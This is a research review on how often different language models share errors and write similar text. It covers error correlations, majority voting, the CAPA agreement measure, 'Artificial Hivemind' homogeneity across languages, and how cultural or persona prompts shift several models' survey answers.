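Gorbett and colleagues measured how often two models accept the same false claim. They tested 15 open models from five families, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, on five datasets. They used both the models' own yes-or-no answers and probes, which are simple classifiers that use a model's internal activations to predict whether a claim is true. With one type of probe, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families, but the share of false claims that both accepted was similar, at 9.8% and 8.9%. With another type, the correlation was also lower across families (0.35, compared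 with 0.42 within them), but the share that both accepted was slightly higher (8.9%, compared with 8.4%).

The formula shows how this can happen. If two models each fail on 20% of items, lowering the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 cuts joint failures from 9.8% to 8.2%. But if the less correlated models each fail on 23% of items, joint failures rise to 9.9%. Joint failure rates for individual pairs in the study ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so belonging to different families is a weak guide to how many mistakes two models share.

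*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found a similarly small difference in models' written answers. Among 15 current models on a mixture of mostly easy tests, error correlations averaged 0.53 within a developer's family and 0.46 across families. On a harder test, the averages were 0.40 and 0.38.

### Votes among models

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option questions about Colombian law. Accuracy ranged from 0.577 for Cohere's Command R to 0.905 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A majority vote of all 15 models scored 0.843, below the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The vote would have corrected most of the models' mistakes if they had failed on different questions.

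The researchers attribute the shortfall to shared errors, but part of it arises because weak models' votes counted as much as strong models' votes. The 15 models averaged about 75% accuracy, and the vote beat 11 of them. A better way to check for shared errors is to compare the vote with the result expected if errors were independent. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time and erred independently, the majority would be right on about 98% of questions. The actual vote was right on only 84%, so the models clearly tended to fail on the same questions.

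Manrique and colleagues also report that failing models chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This figure is not directly comparable with the 60% on HELM. If the 87% is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, then a question that only one model missed counts as full agreement, and the rate expected by chance is well above a third. The models also differed in which questions they missed. All 15 answered 95 questions correctly and all 15 missed five, but only some of the models missed each of the other 205.

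Correlations between pairs of models do not determine how often a larger group fails together. If three models each fail half the time and no two models' failures are correlated, all three might fail together on an eighth of the items, on a quarter, or never. Chen gave 67 models from 21 developers 330 mathematics problems without answer options, and all 67 failed on 17 problems (5.2%). A standard statistical model fitted to the average pairwise correlation predicted 2.1%. Ten models failing on the same sentence is therefore weaker evidence than ten independent failures would be.

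Equally capable models can make different mistakes. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared groups of models selected for diversity with other groups of matching capability. Majority votes in the diverse groups gave fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks and more correct answers on nine. But on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, the diverse groups gained less than one correct answer per 100 questions.

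Grammar correction is closer to translation because the model writes out a corrected text. In *Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of LLMs for Grammatical Error Correction* (2026), no combination of models did significantly better than a single fine-tuned GPT-4o. Across 54 types of error, all the models were good at corrections that follow a rule, such as subject-verb agreement, and weaker at choices that depend on context, such as replacing "big" with "large". Choosing a suitably polite verb also depends on context, so models may share a weakness there too, but the study did not test politeness.

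### A measure that adjusts for accuracy

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, combine joint failure and matching wrong answers in one measure, chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA):

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}, \qquad c_{\text{exp}} = a_1a_2 + \frac{(1-a_1)(1-a_2)}{n-1}$$

Here *c*obs is the average probability that the two models choose the same option. The chance level, *c*exp, is what this probability would be for two unrelated models that give the correct option average probabilities of *a*₁ and *a*₂ and spread the remaining probability evenly over the other *n* − 1 options. A score of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 is the maximum.

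If the two models with 20% error rates and an error correlation of 0.4 answer four-option questions, both are right on 70.4% of them and both are wrong on 10.4%, while *c*exp is 65.3%. CAPA is 0.15 if they never choose the same wrong option, 0.33 if they choose the same one on 60% of the questions both get wrong, as on HELM, and 0.45 if they always do. The error correlation is 0.4 in all three cases because it doesn't depend on which wrong answer a model gives.

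Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. On two sets of hard questions, CAPA rose with accuracy. Strong models thus resemble each other more than weak models do, so extrapolating from GPT-4.5 to another leading model is safer than extrapolating to a small one, at least for answers to exam questions. Manrique and colleagues also found that models clustered by capability and not by developer, but they counted agreement on correct answers too, so the most accurate models were bound to cluster together.

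Similarity also affects automatic judging. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' written answers without seeing the correct ones. All nine scored models higher when their answers resembled the judge's own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. GPT-5-nano may therefore have favoured GPT-4o when it scored translations for Yuan and colleagues. A constant bonus would not change the measured steering effect, but the bonus would not be constant if the cultural prompt moved GPT-4o's wording closer to what GPT-5-nano would write.

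### Why models share mistakes

Models share some mistakes simply because some questions are harder than others. Suppose two models never fail on the easy half of a test and fail independently on 40% of the hard half. Each fails on 20% of the whole test, and both fail on the same 8%, which corresponds to an error correlation of 0.25. Gorbett and colleagues found the same average correlation for the models' own yes-or-no answers after adjusting how readily the models said yes. However, difficulty alone would not lead models to choose the same wrong option. Goel and colleagues also found that CAPA was nearly the same for easy and hard questions, rising only slightly for the hardest.

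Shared training data is a likely cause, but the evidence is indirect because developers rarely publish all of their data. The clearest evidence comes from instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. Goel and colleagues found that CAPA between Falcon3 7B and Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.04 before instruction tuning to 0.17 after it, and they suggest that developers may use similar instruction data. Architecture seemed to matter less. Before instruction tuning, two Falcon models with different architectures were more alike (0.06) than either was to Llama.

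Models may also choose wrong options for reasons unrelated to knowledge, such as a preference for a particular letter. Ding (2026) tested this in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* by comparing GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 graduate-level science questions from the GPQA benchmark. Ding estimated how often the models' wrong answers would match by chance, given how often each model chose each letter when it was wrong.

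| Claude model | Questions that it and GPT-4.1 got wrong | Same wrong option | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 (67%) | 31% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 (71%) | 38% |
| Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 27% |

The match was significantly above chance for Haiku and Sonnet, but not for Opus (p = 0.07). A preference for certain answer letters therefore does not explain all of the agreement, though such preferences do exist. When Ding shuffled the options, GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.29, and it chose the same answer in every order on only 35% of questions.

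One unusual model can also distort results pooled across many models. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together, as they would if the questions needed the same missing knowledge. Apart from overall skill, the largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters, which depended on a single small model, Llama-3.2-1B. Without that model, only a smaller pattern remained.

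Removing the options altogether is a stronger test of whether attractive wrong options make models fail on the same questions. Chen asked the same 79 GPQA questions with and without options. With them, each question got a correct answer from at least one model. Without them, average accuracy fell from 0.66 to 0.51, and every model failed on 10 questions. Attractive wrong options therefore cannot be the only cause of shared failure. The contrast is partly due to guessing, since in a large group at least one model will usually guess the right option out of four. A panel of five models graded the written answers, and an overly strict panel would make failures look shared.

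Errors in the answer key are a more troublesome possibility because they distort comparisons between accurate models most. Suppose the key is wrong for 30 of 1,000 four-option questions. Two strong models that each make real mistakes 5% of the time, independently, will both be marked wrong on about 31 questions. They will give the same answer on 28 of these, or 89%, mostly because both gave the correct answer and were marked against a wrong key. Two weak models that make independent mistakes 40% of the time will both be marked wrong on about 178 questions and give the same answer on only 36% of them. A faulty key could therefore produce the pattern that Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues report, in which more accurate models seem to share more mistakes.

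Test questions and answer keys can contain errors. One of the hardest questions in the Colombian test had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)", and others referred to a document that the models had not received. Ding found a question on which all four models chose D although the key said B. The first version of Chen's grading software extracted the wrong letter from long answers, and its figure for one model's accuracy was off by 26 percentage points.

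Faulty answer keys don't fully explain why models' errors are correlated. Gorbett and colleagues still found a correlation of 0.28 on a dataset of simple curated statements, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two", which has almost no labelling errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts of 568 real events by GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model with the actual outcomes. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, since a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

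### Lower-resource languages

Most of these comparisons used questions in English, and models may be less alike in other languages. In *What if I ask in alia lingua?*, Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) calculated CAPA for eight Gemma and Qwen models on the same 13,844 questions in 20 languages. They used the number of Wikipedia articles in a language as a rough measure of its resources. Different models resembled each other more in languages with many articles, such as English, than in languages with few, such as Amharic. The correlation between average CAPA and the logarithm of the article count was 0.92.

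This suggests that a comparison of models in English will overstate how alike they are in a low-resource language. Guessing may account for much of the drop, because a model that cannot understand a question in Amharic will answer almost at random. Two models that both guess will agree no more than chance predicts, so their CAPA will be near zero even if they have identical gaps in knowledge. The models tested had at most 14 billion parameters, and larger models that understand Amharic better might agree more.

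Mishra and colleagues also found that, on factual questions, one model's answers in two languages were usually more alike than two models' answers in the same language. A finding might therefore be more likely to hold for a new language than for a new model. But each model was less consistent across languages in subjects such as philosophy and sociology than in mathematics and science, and etiquette is probably more like philosophy and sociology.

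### Shared mistakes and changes of prompt

None of these measures shows how answers change under a new prompt. Suppose two models translate 100 emails and both get the level of politeness wrong in the same 20, so their error correlation is 1. A cultural prompt could correct 15 of those emails for one model and none for the other. It could also correct ten emails each for two models that had failed on entirely different ones. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 showed a milder form of this mismatch in the tests by Chlenski and colleagues.

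Some mistakes persist within one model even when the prompt is reworded. The main data in Ding's study came from 53 people who wrote their own prompts and asked each question 50 times. On 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was consistently wrong for everyone who tested it. A mistake that persists across several wordings may also persist under a cultural prompt, although the prompts in Ding's study differed only in how they asked for the answer and did not supply missing knowledge.

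Kim and colleagues came closest to testing a change of prompt on many models. They collected résumé ratings with a short prompt and with a longer one that spelled out the criteria, much as an instructional prompt spells out norms. The two sets of ratings were strongly correlated, so the main analysis used only those from the longer prompt. But adding the same amount to every rating doesn't change a correlation. If the longer prompt had raised all of one model's ratings by two points and left another's unchanged, both models would still have shown a perfect correlation between prompts.

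## Comparisons of the text that different models write

Two models that choose the same wrong options in a test could still write quite different translations. A test question usually has one correct answer, but a translator can word a sentence in many acceptable ways. For example, an English email asking for two more days could be translated into many different polite Japanese emails.

Researchers have mostly compared models' writing on open-ended requests, such as for a slogan or a metaphor. Translation leaves less room for variation because every acceptable version has to keep the meaning of the source text. But much of the variation that remains possible is in tone and forms of address, which cultural steering tries to change.

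### Turning texts into a similarity score

An embedding model converts a text into a long list of numbers, called its embedding. Developers train it so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. We can picture each list as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two arrows, **u** and **v**:

$$\cos(\mathbf{u},\mathbf{v}) = \frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}}$$

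The score is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If each text had only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would score 24/25 = 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) would score 0.

To measure how much a model repeats itself, researchers collect many answers to one prompt and average the similarity score over all pairs. Fifty answers make 1,225 pairs. To compare two models, they pair every answer from one with every answer from the other.

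Embeddings mostly reflect topic and meaning, so comparing them can miss other differences between translations. A curt and a deferential translation of the same email have the same topic and nearly the same meaning, so their embeddings would probably be very similar. Similar embeddings are therefore weak evidence that two models chose the same level of politeness.

### The "Artificial Hivemind"

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,070 open-ended English requests from real conversations with chatbots. They used 100 of these requests to test more than 70 models and focused on 25 of the models. Each model answered each request 50 times at a temperature of 1.0, sampling only from the most likely tokens that together made up 90% of the probability (top-p 0.9).

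Despite this randomness, the average similarity among a model's 50 answers exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Different models also wrote similar text, with pairs averaging between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.82 with one of Alibaba's Qwen models and 0.81 with GPT-4o. Answers to unrelated prompts scored only 0.1 to 0.2.

Some answers even had the same wording. When asked to describe a range of slim iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two Qwen models produced an identical motto for a self-help page, although that is less surprising for models from one developer. For each prompt, the 50 most similar answers from all 25 models came from about eight models on average.

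The best-known example is a prompt that asks for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues reported that the answers formed two clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

### A stricter baseline

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that the similarity of answers to unrelated prompts is too low a baseline. Any two sensible answers to the same prompt share a topic and some vocabulary, so their similarity will be far above 0.2 even if their ideas differ. A fairer baseline is the similarity of two answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as one that describes time as a river and one that describes it as a thief.

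They measured this baseline on answers that the original authors had shared with them, from 43 of the models. They identified different ideas by grouping the embeddings and, separately, by having a language model label the main idea of each answer. The median similarity was 0.72 with the first method and 0.70 with the second.

| Pairs of answers to the same prompt | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
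| All pairs, as Jiang and colleagues reported | 81% | 61% |
| Different ideas, grouped by embedding | 61% | 32% |
| Different ideas, labelled by a language model | 54% | 20% |

The first row comes from a run that used a sampling method intended to increase variety. Even so, its pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, so some of the repetition is real. But the lowest average between two models, 0.71, is about what the models would score if they gave different ideas.

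Very different sets of answers can also have the same average similarity. Suppose that pairs of answers with the same idea score 0.85 and other pairs score 0.70. An average of 0.80 then means that two thirds of the pairs share an idea, which would happen if about 82% of the answers used one idea and the rest all used different ones. Answers that were all mild variations on each other could have the same average.

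The re-evaluation did not find the two clusters of time metaphors. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 new answers from 15 models made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and had a language model label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers and a weaver in 13.6%, less often than a sculptor or a pickpocket. In the original data, a river appeared in 90.2% of the answers and weaving in 3.3%. Both sets thus had one dominant metaphor and many rare ones, which is a more accurate description than two clusters but hardly makes the models look more varied on this prompt.

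Of the 12 topics, which included love, travel and food, time was also the one on which responses from the same model varied least. A reader who judges from the river metaphor alone will therefore overestimate how much models repeat themselves on other topics.

Neither team had a human baseline. Comparing time to a river is an ancient idea, and people might do it just as often as the models. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with online participants but discarded it because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers. The lack of a baseline also makes it hard to interpret the finding that the 50 most similar answers came from about eight models. If the models were indistinguishable, those answers would come from about 22 of the 25, but nobody knows what the number would be for 25 people with different ways of writing.

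### One-word answers

In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked models for single words and compared the answers by counting exact matches instead of using embeddings. Parikh gave 105 models 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree", eight times each. Oak made up 95% of the trees and hammer 95% of the tools. In 28 of the 96 categories, one word made up at least 80% of the answers. When the prompt was simply to pick a word, 46% of the answers were "serendipity".

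The census also compares the models with people, although the comparison is not closely matched. Parikh took the human answers from an older study in which American students listed members of various categories, and used only the first item each student gave. The models' answers were more concentrated than the students' in 18 of the 20 shared categories. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students'. For trees, only 31% of the students named oak first.

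Parikh gave each model one vote in the 14 categories with full data on the students. The models' top answer matched the students' in only five, so the models were not simply repeating the students' favourites. They were not simply choosing common words either, since potato is a more frequent word than carrot, but carrot made up 92% of the 828 vegetables they named and potato appeared only 4 times.

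Some models were much less conventional than others. Parikh scored each model by the average surprisal of its answers, where surprisal is −log₂ of an answer's probability among all the other models' answers. Each extra bit means the answers are half as likely. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most conventional, at 1.00 bits, and Microsoft's Phi-4 the least, at 5.30. Models from leading American labs averaged 1.54 bits, compared with 2.33 for small open models and 2.50 for models that hobbyists or companies had tuned to play characters. Parikh did not include GPT-4.5, but GPT-4o scored 1.63 and GPT-4.1 scored 1.43. As with exam answers, another leading model is probably a better stand-in for GPT-4.5 than a small model is.

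Even two versions of the same model can differ. V3-0324 scored 1.61 bits and V3.2 scored 3.23, although DeepSeek built both on the same base model. Their most common answers differed in 40 of the 96 categories. Much of the gap in scores came from V3.2's more varied sampling, and the gap shrank when Parikh requested a temperature of zero. A result for one version of a model may therefore need to be checked again when the developer releases the next version.

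Parikh also tested open models at successive stages of training. Their answers shifted most towards the common ones during supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train a model on example conversations. Even before fine-tuning, the models ranked the most common answer first among the leading candidates in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. Models from different companies may therefore agree partly because they learned from similar text, and partly because similar fine-tuning makes them stick to the most likely answer.

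### Similar answers to a changed prompt

Parikh also changed one of the prompts, which is closer to what cultural steering does. When asked for "an unusual fruit", 44 models named 12 different fruits between them, compared with four under the plain prompt. The extra word moved many models away from apple, but 44% of the answers were durian and 34% were rambutan.

Cultural prompts might work similarly. The words "Japanese supervisor" could lead many models to the same set phrases, and a finding about one model would then often hold for others. However, "unusual fruit" has a few famous examples in English, and there may be no such obvious way to refuse a Khmer supervisor.

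Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of their metaphor prompts, such as telling the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. All five increased the average spread of the embeddings within models. Among answers that the labelling model could classify, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% under the strongest rewordings. The number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, so some of the extra spread probably came from different wording of the same ideas. These results are averages over 15 models, and individual models may have responded to different degrees.

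### Thirteen languages

*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison beyond English. It used 30 prompts in each of 13 languages, taken from a public collection of prompts and replies written by volunteers. Ten of the languages were European, including English, Russian, Catalan and Basque, and the other three were Chinese, Japanese and Vietnamese. Each prompt had at least three human replies, which served as the baseline missing from the earlier work.

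The researchers ran 23 models from the OLMo 2, Qwen3, Gemma 3, Mistral and Aya Expanse families. All are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and they range from 270 million to 235 billion parameters. Each model answered every prompt 50 times with the sampling settings that Jiang and colleagues had used, for a total of 448,500 answers.

| Two answers to the same prompt from | Average cosine similarity |
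|---|---|
| the same model | 0.857 |
| two different models | 0.750 |
| two different people | 0.657 |

The fairest comparison is between different models and different people, where the gap is 0.093. The gap between one model and different people is larger, at 0.200, but part of it is unavoidable because a person who answered the same prompt 50 times would also repeat favourite ideas. On all 390 prompts, answers from two models were less alike on average than repeated answers from one model.

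Texts by different models were more alike than texts by different people in 12 of the 13 languages, including Japanese. The reverse was true in Basque. All 13 differences were statistically significant.

The finding about repetition within a model is better supported than the finding about different models. Davey and colleagues used only one embedding model to compare different models, but they repeated the within-model comparison with two other embedding models and with a measure that only counts shared four-character sequences. In every language, texts from the same model resembled each other more than texts by different people did, although in Basque the difference was often too small to be significant.

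Length may also explain some of the similarity, because longer texts on the same topic may have more in common. The models' answers averaged 2,337 characters and the human ones 585. Cutting every answer to 500 characters barely changed the within-model gap, but the researchers did not repeat that check for different models. They also left in the reasoning that five of the Qwen models wrote before answering, which could have made those five models look more alike than their answers were.

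### When nonsense passes for variety

Outside English, small models sometimes wrote incoherent strings of characters. These strings have little in common with sensible answers or with each other, so they lower the average similarity just as original ideas would. This made Gemma-3 270M and Gemma-3 1B appear highly diverse in Japanese and Basque.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much nonsense can lower the average similarity between two models. Suppose that sensible answers have a similarity of 0.80 to each other, and that nonsense has a similarity of 0.30 to any answer. If one model always writes sensibly and the other writes nonsense 40% of the time, their average similarity is 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.60. That is below the human average of 0.657, even though the two models agree closely whenever both make sense.

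The same problem appears in the real data, where 245 of the 253 possible pairs of models were more alike than the people were. The other eight pairs all included Gemma-3 270M or Qwen3 0.6B, two small models that often wrote nonsense in languages other than English. The overall averages probably understate how alike the coherent models are, because they include these two.

The Basque result is poor evidence that models diverge in low-resource languages. Basque is the only clearly low-resource language in the study, and its average includes the broken small models. The 30 Basque prompts were not translations of the prompts in other languages, so they may have covered topics on which people tend to agree. The embedding model may also handle Basque badly. Guessing could have similarly distorted Mishra and colleagues' comparison of exam answers.

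### Competence and repetition

Davey and colleagues also asked why the gap between models and people varied. For 21 of the models, they measured competence in each language by having the model translate 1,012 English sentences into it and scoring the results with chrF++. They then fitted a regression of roughly this form for model *m* and language *l*:

$$W_{ml} - H_l = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{competence}_{ml} + \beta_2\,\text{resources}_l + \dots + u_m + v_l + \varepsilon_{ml}$$

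*W* is the similarity among one model's own answers, and *H* is the similarity among people's answers. The terms *u* and *v* let the average level differ by model and by language, and *ε* is the remaining error. The resource measure was the logarithm of the number of Wikipedia articles in the language. The omitted terms are tokenizer fertility and the variety of word forms in the language.

Only competence clearly predicted the gap. An increase of one standard deviation in competence went with an increase of about 0.04 in the gap, which averaged 0.20. Models that translated better into a language also repeated themselves more in it. This pattern held across models within a language, but it vanished when the researchers averaged the models and compared languages. The finding therefore gives no reason to expect less repetition in a language just because models handle it badly on average.

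Nonsensical answers may again explain part of this pattern. The effect of competence remained when the researchers dropped combinations in which fewer than 80% of the answers were in the right language. But language-identification software can recognise Basque words in nonsensical text, so this check may have missed some of them.

The regression also leaves open how alike different models are, since it includes only each model's similarity to itself. The two are connected by an upper limit. If *W*₁ and *W*₂ are two models' similarities to themselves and *B* is the similarity between them, then for large numbers of answers

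$$B \le \sqrt{W_1W_2}$$

If both models' self-similarity rises from 0.80 to 0.90, so does the limit on *B*. But *B* could stay at 0.70, for example if one model nearly always compares time to a river and the other nearly always compares it to a thief. Greater competence could therefore make each model more repetitive without making the two more alike.

The regression is also weak evidence that a language's resource level doesn't matter. It found no significant effect of resource level, but only one of the 12 languages was low-resource, so it could easily have missed a real effect. The 12 languages did not include Khmer or any South Asian language.

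### Variation in translations

There is less evidence about variation in translations. *Improving Term Evaluation in Machine Translation* (2026) compared human translations between English and French with those of four medium-sized language models. In academic prose, the human translators varied their technical terms more than the models did, often for reasons of meaning, but in speech transcripts the models varied terms more. Whether models write more uniformly than people may therefore depend on the kind of text, even within one language pair.

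In the same study, requiring the models to use preferred terms from a glossary made their translations more accurate and consistent but removed some acceptable variation. An instructional prompt that lists Japanese set phrases might also reduce variation. Readers who rate emails one at a time would be unlikely to notice, because they would have to compare many emails to see, for example, that all of them apologise in the same words. *Losing our Tail, Again* (2025) likewise argues that diversity is not a property of a single translation.

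## Cultural prompts and personas tested on several models

Yuan and colleagues varied both the cultural prompt and the model, which few other translation experiments have done. Researchers have tested cultural prompts on many more models with survey questions, because international surveys already record how people in dozens of countries answer them. They typically ask a model the questions plainly, then ask again with an instruction such as "answer as a person from Japan", and check whether the second answers are closer to those of Japanese respondents. Comparing each model's answers with and without the instruction directly measures how much the instruction steers them.

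Answering a survey is much simpler than translating an email, because the model only has to pick a number or an option. A model that knows how Japanese people view authority may still choose the wrong verb when writing to a supervisor. Survey studies are therefore better evidence of whether models respond alike when a prompt names a country than of how well they would translate.

### Measuring the distance to a country's answers

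Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2024) set the pattern for many later studies in *Cultural bias and cultural alignment of large language models*. They gave OpenAI models ten questions from large international surveys, on subjects such as happiness, trust in other people and national pride. A statistical procedure turns the ten answers into a position on a two-dimensional map. One axis runs from survival to self-expression, the other from traditional to secular values. For model *m* and country *c*, the steering effect is then

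$$\text{gain}_{mc} = \lVert \mathbf{x}_m - \mathbf{h}_c \rVert - \lVert \mathbf{x}_{mc} - \mathbf{h}_c \rVert$$

Here **x**ₘ is the model's position when the prompt names no country, **x**ₘ꜀ is its position when the prompt names country *c*, and **h**꜀ is the average position of that country's people. A negative gain means the prompt moved the model further from **h**꜀. The gain cannot exceed the distance the model moved, but it can be much smaller if the model moves in the wrong direction or overshoots.

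When the prompt named no country, the models' answers resembled those of Western countries. Two papers disagree about the effect of naming one. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes all five GPT models as close to English-speaking and Protestant European values whatever country the prompt named. Eren, Michalak and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, write that naming a country reduced the distance for many countries. They repeated the method on five open-weight models and found the same thing. The table shows the average distance to all the countries on the map.

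| Model | No country named | Country named | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.217 | 0.973 | 1.244 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.789 | 1.688 | 1.101 |
| Llama 4 | 2.819 | 2.006 | 0.813 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.085 | 2.008 | 1.077 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.153 | 1.778 | 1.375 |

All five models moved closer, so the average effect had the same direction in open models as in OpenAI's closed ones. The size of the gain varied and had almost no correlation with the starting distance.

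Eren and colleagues also used software to rewrite the cultural instruction for each model, trying many versions and keeping whichever brought the answers closest to the human ones. They tested the chosen instructions on countries the software had not used. The best method reduced the distance between Llama 4's answers and the human ones from 2.006 to 0.818. For Llama 3.3, the same method gave a distance of 1.350, worse than the 0.973 from the plain sentence "You are a citizen of [country]." A more elaborate cultural prompt can therefore improve one model's results and worsen another's, even when it is tuned separately for each.

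### Eight models and six countries

*The American Ghost in the Machine* (Luther and Brown, 2025) compared eight large models from five developers. It used Geert Hofstede's 24-question survey, which scores countries on six dimensions, including individualism and acceptance of unequal power. Each model answered every question 50 times as "an average person" and another 50 times as an average person from each of China, France, India, Iran, Japan and the United States. A model's distance to a country is the sum of the absolute differences between their scores on the six dimensions, and the table shows the total distance to all six countries.

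| Model | No country named | Country named | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 1,234 | 931 | −25% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1,215 | 1,050 | −14% |
| GPT-5 | 1,174 | 1,006 | −14% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1,037 | 792 | −24% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1,015 | 978 | −4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1,011 | 896 | −11% |
| GPT-4 | 710 | 668 | −6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 699 | 962 | +38% |

Seven of the eight models moved closer overall. The percentages here are shares of the starting distance, but Luther and Brown divide by the distance after prompting, so they report a 31% improvement for DeepSeek-V3.1.

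The correlation between a model's starting distance and its gain is 0.80, but this is not evidence that models that start further away respond better to the prompt. The gain is the starting distance minus the final one, so a model with an unusually large starting distance will tend to show a large gain whatever the prompt does. If the starting and final distances in this table were unrelated, the correlation would be even higher, at 0.86.

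The results also varied by country. The total distance fell by 22% for India and 19% for Japan, but rose by 4% for Iran and 13.6% for France. When answering as French people, all eight models were closer to the United States than to France. Luther and Brown write that the French prompt shifted every model towards the United States, but by their own figures it shifted only five. The fit to France worsened for five models and improved for three, and Llama 3.1 alone accounts for 60% of the net increase in distance.

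The published distances give an average gain of 17 points across the 48 combinations of model and country. Differences between models account for 24% of the variation in gains, and differences between countries for 18%. The remaining 58% is specific to particular combinations of model and country. For example, DeepSeek-V3.1 moved 154 points closer to Japan but 56 further from France, while GPT-5 moved only 3 points closer to Japan and 47 closer to France.

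Some of that 58% is random variation, which the design cannot separate out because it has only one batch of answers per combination. But this leftover part is typically about 50 points, three times the average gain. The interactions in the earlier equation are therefore not small compared with *S*, and one model's result for one country is weak evidence about another model's result for another country. *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, which tested Chinese and English prompts about depression, also reports that the effect of a cultural prompt may depend on the model.

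The scoring adds another uncertainty. Hofstede's formulas include a constant for each dimension, which Luther and Brown set so that the midpoint of the scores was 50. A different constant would raise or lower every model's score by the same amount. It would not change how far a prompt moved a model's score, but it could turn a move towards a country's score into a move away from it.

### Large moves and small gains

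When the prompt named Japan, GPT-5's scores moved by a total of 359 points across all six dimensions, but their distance to Japan's scores shrank by less than 3. Its individualism score fell from 78 to −4 and its indulgence score from 84 to −11, while its score for acceptance of unequal power rose from 14 to 84. Luther and Brown suggest that the scores of GPT-5 and GPT-4.1, which varied most between countries, moved too far.

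*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) measured the move and the gain separately for four newer models. The study used 101 questions from the World Values Survey, 13 combinations of language and country, and three ways of naming the country. The user mentioned being from the country ("I am from Kenya"), the prompt asked the model to answer as if it came from there, or the prompt asked how someone from there would answer. All distances run from 0 to 1, and the starting point is the model's answer to the plain question in English.

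| Model | Gain, "I am from" | Move, persona | Gain, persona | Move, forecast | Gain, forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.007 | 0.193 | 0.031 | 0.261 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.018 | 0.192 | 0.019 | 0.209 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.038 | 0.216 | 0.059 | 0.238 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.007 | 0.169 + 0.047 = 0.216 | 0.020 | 0.255 | 0.034 |

The last row gives Qwen's shift under the persona prompt as a sum of two parts. Qwen shifted by 0.169 when the user only mentioned the country, and by another 0.047 when the prompt asked for a persona.

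The models' answers moved by similar amounts, but the gains in fit differed up to fourfold. With the forecasting prompt, the gain was about 30% of the movement for GPT-5.4 and Gemini, 13% for Qwen and 9% for Claude. Gemini's figures leave out more questions than the other models' because it declined to answer or hedged on about a fifth of the questions. Checking only whether a second model responds to the prompt as strongly as the first would miss most of this difference.

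Wording also mattered more for some models than for others. Asking for a forecast instead of a persona more than doubled GPT-5.4's gain but didn't change Claude's. Of the three wordings, mentioning the user's country is the closest to telling a translator who the reader is, and it had the smallest effect on every model. However, an audience-targeted translation prompt is a clearer instruction because it asks for a suitable tone.

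The measure is limited because each model gives one answer, while a country's people give many. If 62% of Egyptians say yes to a question and 38% say no, the best single answer is yes, which still has a distance of 0.38. A model therefore scores best by always giving the typical answer, even though this portrays the country as far more uniform than it is.

The ranking of countries varied less across models than the size of the gains. Jordan gained most from the forecasting prompt in three of the four models, and Egypt, India, China, Kenya and Colombia also ranked high. Great Britain, Canada and the United States did not gain much in any model, probably because the models' default answers are already close to those of English-speaking countries. Qwen's answers for all three got worse. Eren and colleagues saw a similar contrast with GPT-OSS 120B, whose tuned prompt brought it 4.29 units closer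 to Jordan but only 0.14 closer to the United States.

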